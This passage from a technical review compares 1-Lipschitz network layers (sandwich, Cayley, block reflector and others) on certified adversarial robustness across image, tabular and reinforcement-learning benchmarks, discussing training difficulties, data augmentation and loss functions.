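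All the networks used MaxMin activations and the same loss function and optimizer. Those for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had 26 convolutions and a final linear layer, and those for larger images had more convolutions. The networks came in four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. Because some layers take much longer to train than others, Prach and his co-authors fixed the training time instead of the number of epochs, at 2, 10 or 24 hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. For each layer, size and data set, they tried 16 random combinations of learning rate and weight decay and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on images held out from the training set.

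*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) explains in its technical appendix why it left out sandwich layers. During training of a small sandwich network, the gradient norm was 0.18 at the final linear layer but only $3.4 \times 10^{-7}$ at the first convolution. If every layer shrank the gradient by the same factor, each passed back about 60% of it. Such shrinkage is plausible for ReLU sandwich layers, because a neuron that is off passes nothing back and the layer has no skip connection to carry the gradient around it. The paper also reports numerical errors, which it investigated with a simpler version of the layer that had no $\Psi$.

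This failure doesn't contradict Wang and Manchester's results, because their certified image networks were much shallower, with six or eight convolutions. At 60% per layer, eight layers would still pass on about 1.7% of the gradient, whereas 26 layers would pass on about two millionths. The optimizer may matter too. Wang and Manchester used Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a layer with tiny gradients can still learn. Prach and his co-authors used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which takes tiny steps when gradients are tiny. They suggest trying Adam in future work. They don't report any sandwich network's accuracy.

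Their objection concerns training, and they don't dispute the layer's guarantee. They excluded another published method, ECO, for the more serious reason that its released code produced layers with Lipschitz constants above 1.

### What the Cayley orthogonal layer achieved

The Cayley orthogonal layer is the most similar to the sandwich layer in this comparison, as it also uses a Cayley transform at each frequency. The table gives the certified accuracy at 36/255, in percent, for the best of the four network sizes after 24 hours of training.

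| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 |
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 |
| LOT | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 |
| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 |
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 |
| BCOP | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 |

The Cayley layer came last on CIFAR-10 and tied for last on CIFAR-100. Slow training may be part of the reason. In two hours on CIFAR-10, the largest Cayley network completed 17 epochs, versus 83 for AOL and 194 for CPL. Its certified accuracy was 45.9% after two hours and 60.1% after 24. But slowness can't be the whole explanation, since LOT is even slower and reached higher accuracy.

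Prach and his co-authors suspect that the deciding factor is how easily a layer can act as the identity, passing its input through unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC can do this through a skip connection or something close to one. AOL and LOT start training near the identity, while BCOP and Cayley do neither. When layers like these last two alternate with MaxMin, the activations of different images become more alike as they pass through the network. The class scores then differ less, and the certified radii shrink. The pattern doesn't always hold, since SLL did no better than Cayley on CIFAR-100.

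If this explanation is right, a sandwich layer's starting values could matter a lot. With $X = 0$, $Y \approx -0.414\,I$ and a large enough bias, a ReLU sandwich layer only shifts its input by a constant, so a deep sandwich network could start close to the identity. Prach and his co-authors don't say how they initialised their sandwich network.

Sandwich convolutions would also share the high memory use of Cayley convolutions. During training, a Cayley convolution must store about $\tfrac32 s^2c^2$ numbers for its transform, where $s$ is the image side and $c$ the number of channels. For 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image, that is about 6.3 million numbers, compared with about 184,000 for AOL or SLL. A sandwich convolution uses two matrices per frequency instead of one, so it should need even more memory.

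The amount of computation also grows with image size. On Imagenette, a ten-class dataset used at 256 × 256 pixels, the best Cayley network reached a certified accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 82.4% for CPL. The layers that build or rescale their kernels directly did better there because that computation doesn't depend on image size.

Wang and Manchester report certified accuracies at 36/255 of 35.3% on CIFAR-100 and 24.7% on TinyImageNet for sandwich networks, higher than any in the table. But they also used last layer normalisation, which Prach and his co-authors did not, so the difference can't be attributed to the sandwich layer alone.

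### 121 tabular data sets

Sandwich layers trained successfully in an independent test by Juston and colleagues, who compared sandwich, orthogonal, AOL and SLL networks with the feedforward and residual versions of their own LDLᵀ construction. The test used 121 classification problems from the UCI repository, a public collection of data sets from fields such as physics, geology and biology.

Each network had four hidden layers with 32 to 512 neurons each, depending on the data set, and a normalised last layer. Juston and colleagues trained for at most 100 epochs with AdamW and stopped early if validation accuracy stalled. They repeated each experiment on four splits of the data and report that deeper networks gave the same ranking.

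They ranked the six methods on each data set from 1 (best) to 6 and averaged the ranks. A few data sets with very large differences affect the average rank less than they affect the average accuracy.

| Method | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 2.57 | 2.02 | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| LDLᵀ, residual | 3.44 | 2.72 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 2.55 |
| Orthogonal | 3.83 | 3.42 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.47 |
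| SLL | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.41 | 3.36 | 3.31 |
| LDLᵀ, feedforward | 2.43 | 3.79 | 4.06 | 4.14 | 4.20 |
| AOL | 5.11 | 5.64 | 5.60 | 5.73 | 5.56 |

Sandwich and feedforward LDLᵀ networks had nearly the same mean clean accuracy, at 72.15% and 72.23%. Sandwich networks were more accurate on 62 data sets and less accurate on 59. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the paired accuracies showed no significant difference ($p = 0.86$).

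Sandwich networks led at every certified radius. At 36/255, they beat the residual LDLᵀ networks on 80 data sets and lost on 41, with a median lead of 1.7 points. They beat orthogonal networks on 96 data sets and lost on 24, with one tie and a median lead of 2.8 points, and they beat SLL on 97 and lost on 24. The lead over orthogonal networks grew with the radius. At 108/255, sandwich networks won on 106 data sets and lost on 15, with a median lead of 4.1 points.

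Pairwise Wilcoxon tests confirmed the sandwich networks' lead over every rival at all four radii. Under the Nemenyi test, average ranks must differ by at least 0.685 to be significantly different. The gap between sandwich and residual LDLᵀ networks barely exceeds this threshold at the three smaller radii and is only 0.64 at the largest. The lead over orthogonal, SLL and AOL networks is much clearer.

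This result is convincing partly because Juston and colleagues would have benefited from the opposite outcome. If the code contains the same error as the printed formulas for residual LDLᵀ blocks, the sandwich networks' true lead could be larger.

The networks had equal widths but different numbers of parameters. The largest sandwich network had about 1.52 million and the largest orthogonal one about 0.69 million. Some of the extra parameters are redundant, but the comparison doesn't show which layer would do better with the same training time or memory.

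The tabular results are weak evidence of how sandwich layers perform in image networks. The tabular networks are small and fully connected, so they need no convolutions or Fourier transforms, and with four hidden layers they are shallower than the networks whose gradients vanished in the image comparison. The radii also aren't comparable. A perturbation of 36/255 has a fixed meaning for pixels between 0 and 1, but in a table of ages or chemical concentrations its size depends on how the program scales each column. Juston and colleagues trained no networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet because their convolutions took too much computation.

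The benchmark tests whether the wider set of weights helps when every layer is easy to train. Orthogonal layers are a special case of sandwich layers if both use ReLU, and the sandwich networks outperform them on many different problems, which suggests that the extra freedom is useful.

### Block reflector layers

Image classifiers with certificates have improved considerably since 2023, mostly without sandwich layers. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build an orthogonal matrix from a free matrix $V$ that has more rows than columns:

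$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

The matrix $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of $V$. Subtracting the projection twice flips the sign of that part of the vector and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector's length stays the same. If $V$ has half as many columns as rows, $V^\top V$ has half the side length of $W$, so inverting it takes about an eighth of the work of inverting a matrix the size of $W$. Lai and colleagues apply the formula at each frequency to get convolutions.

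A single block reflector can't represent every orthogonal matrix. For example, it can't be a rotation by 90°, because applying it twice always gives back the original vector. With $V = (1, 0)^\top$ the formula gives $\mathrm{diag}(-1, 1)$, and with $V = (1, -1)^\top$ it gives the matrix that swaps the two coordinates. Applying the first and then the second does rotate the plane by 90°.

The formula also needs no iterative approximation, whereas SOC cuts off an infinite series and LOT stops Newton's method after a fixed number of steps. Lai and colleagues found that LOT could lose orthogonality when started from other initial weights, which would invalidate its certificates. Sandwich layers share this advantage with block reflectors, since the Cayley transform is exact up to rounding.

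The table compares the best figures, in percent, for sandwich networks and for networks built from block reflector layers. Lai and colleagues call their main network BRONet. LipConvNet is a plain convolutional architecture that other researchers had used for orthogonal layers.

| Data set | Network | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Sandwich, 26M parameters | None | 46.3 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
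| | BRONet, 68M parameters | None | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| | BRONet, 68M parameters | 1 million | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| TinyImageNet | Sandwich, 39M parameters | None | 33.4 | 24.7 | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| | LipConvNet with block reflectors | None | 40.7 | 28.4 | 19.2 | 12.5 |

Lai and colleagues copied the sandwich network's CIFAR-100 figures from Wang and Manchester, so their table doesn't test those figures independently. Neither of these papers nor the one by Prach and his co-authors reports a sandwich result for CIFAR-10, so they give no figure to compare with BRONet's certified accuracy of 78.3% at 36/255 on that data set.

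Without generated images, the newer networks were clearly better on clean images and at small radii, but at a radius of 108/255 the two were equal on CIFAR-100 and the sandwich network was 0.9 points ahead on TinyImageNet. The loss functions may account for some of this, since a larger offset lowers clean accuracy and raises certified accuracy at large radii.

### Separating the layer from the loss, the size and the data

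The gain from 35.3% to 49.1% on CIFAR-100 combines several changes. Lai and colleagues report the effect of each, starting from LiResNet, the residual architecture that Hu, Leino and colleagues used for their 2023 results. The table shows how many points of certified accuracy each change added at 36/255 and at 108/255. Each row includes the changes above it.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
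|---|---|---|---|
| Add generated training images | +8.3 / +10.2 | +8.2 / +7.3 | +3.1 / +2.0 |
| Replace the loss function | 0.0 / +1.1 | +0.5 / +1.1 | +1.0 / +1.7 |
| Use block reflector layers | +0.2 / +0.3 | +0.2 / −0.4 | +1.3 / +1.0 |

ImageNet is a much larger and more varied set of photographs. The last ImageNet row in the table also includes a change in how the network shrinks the image, so the layer contributed less than that row suggests. In a separate breakdown without generated images, the layer added 0.5 points at 36/255 on ImageNet.

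The generated images came from diffusion models, which learn to produce new pictures resembling their training data. These images contributed far more than the new layer on both CIFAR data sets. In another example from the literature, given in the technical appendix on the seven layers, a LOT network with 27 million parameters reached 64.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. With generated images, one with 5 million parameters reached 69.1%.

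Lai and colleagues also tested seven kinds of convolution in the same LiResNet design, with the same loss and the same generated images. At 36/255, certified accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.4% to 49.1% on CIFAR-100. The Cayley orthogonal layer reached 77.7% and 48.7%, although they used six convolutional layers for it instead of twelve because of memory limits. On CIFAR-10, the Cayley layer was 5.2 points behind SOC in the earlier comparison but 0.5 points behind here. The ranking of layers therefore depends heavily on the network around them.

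One of the seven was an ordinary convolution trained with a penalty on its estimated spectral norm. It reached 78.1% on CIFAR-10, nearly matching the block reflectors. Training that takes the bound into account can apparently make up for the looseness of a simple layer-by-layer bound, which weakens the practical case for a tighter one. The sandwich layer was not among the seven, so we don't know whether it would have clearly outperformed them.

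The new loss function, which Lai and colleagues call Logit Annealing, addresses the limited capacity of networks with a small Lipschitz bound. Such a network can't give every training image a large gap between scores, and a loss that keeps rewarding larger gaps wastes capacity on images that are already safe. For an image whose correct class has probability $p$ after the usual offset, the new loss is

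$$-T\,(1-p)^{\beta}\log p,$$

where $T$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Without the factor $(1-p)^\beta$, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with a scale. With $\beta = 2$, for example, the factor is 0.25 for an image with $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 for one with $p = 0.9$, so training concentrates on the first image. The effect was not always positive. For the smaller BRONet on CIFAR-10 without generated images, the new loss raised certified accuracy from 68.9% to 69.7% at 36/255 but lowered it from 42.7% to 40.7% at 108/255.

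Increasing BRONet from 37 to 68 million parameters added only 1.3 points at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. In the seven-layer comparison, networks with about 25 million parameters usually did better than those with 100 million, because the larger ones completed fewer training epochs in the same time.

### How much more data helps

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so adding the 4 million generated images in Lai and colleagues' experiments doubles the training set more than six times. LiResNet gained 8.3 points from them at 36/255, an average of about 1.3 points per doubling. The total gain is more than four times the 1.9-point gap between the best and worst layers in the same architecture.

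These gains also complicate Prach and Lampert's earlier impression that networks with Lipschitz bound 1 struggle more to fit their training data than to generalise. If fitting were the only difficulty, extra training images would help little. Large networks such as LiResNet seem to have enough capacity that generalisation matters too.

The 2023 results for sandwich layers can't be compared directly with the records of 2025 and 2026, because Wang and Manchester trained without generated images. Adding such images alone improved LiResNet by about 8 points on CIFAR-100, which is more than the 5-point gap between the sandwich network and the best BRONet trained without such images.

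### Scaling to billions of parameters

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled 1-Lipschitz networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. They report improvements in certified accuracy of up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. They also claim the best clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

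Their design avoids convolutions. It shifts parts of the activations across the image to combine information from neighbouring pixels, then mixes the channels at each position with orthogonal matrices. Manifold optimisation therefore only has to keep ordinary matrices orthogonal. A sandwich convolution needs Fourier transforms and one matrix inverse per frequency, which would take a lot of computation at that scale.

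Hu and colleagues use an activation based on the absolute value. Every ReLU sandwich network can also be written with norm-bounded matrices and absolute values, so the functions the two families can compute are more similar than their layers suggest. The difference in results is probably due more to scale and ease of training than to which functions each layer can represent.

### Reinforcement learning

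In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions to take, and a small disturbance in what it observes can lead to a bad action. The evidence on sandwich layers in this area comes from the inventors' own group, so it isn't independent confirmation. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained networks to swing up a pendulum and to play the Atari game Pong. Networks with smaller Lipschitz bounds withstood noise, disturbances and targeted attacks better than unconstrained ones. Spectral normalisation severely reduced performance in undisturbed conditions, whereas sandwich layers improved robustness without that loss. As in the tabular results, the less restrictive layer did better under the same kind of guarantee.
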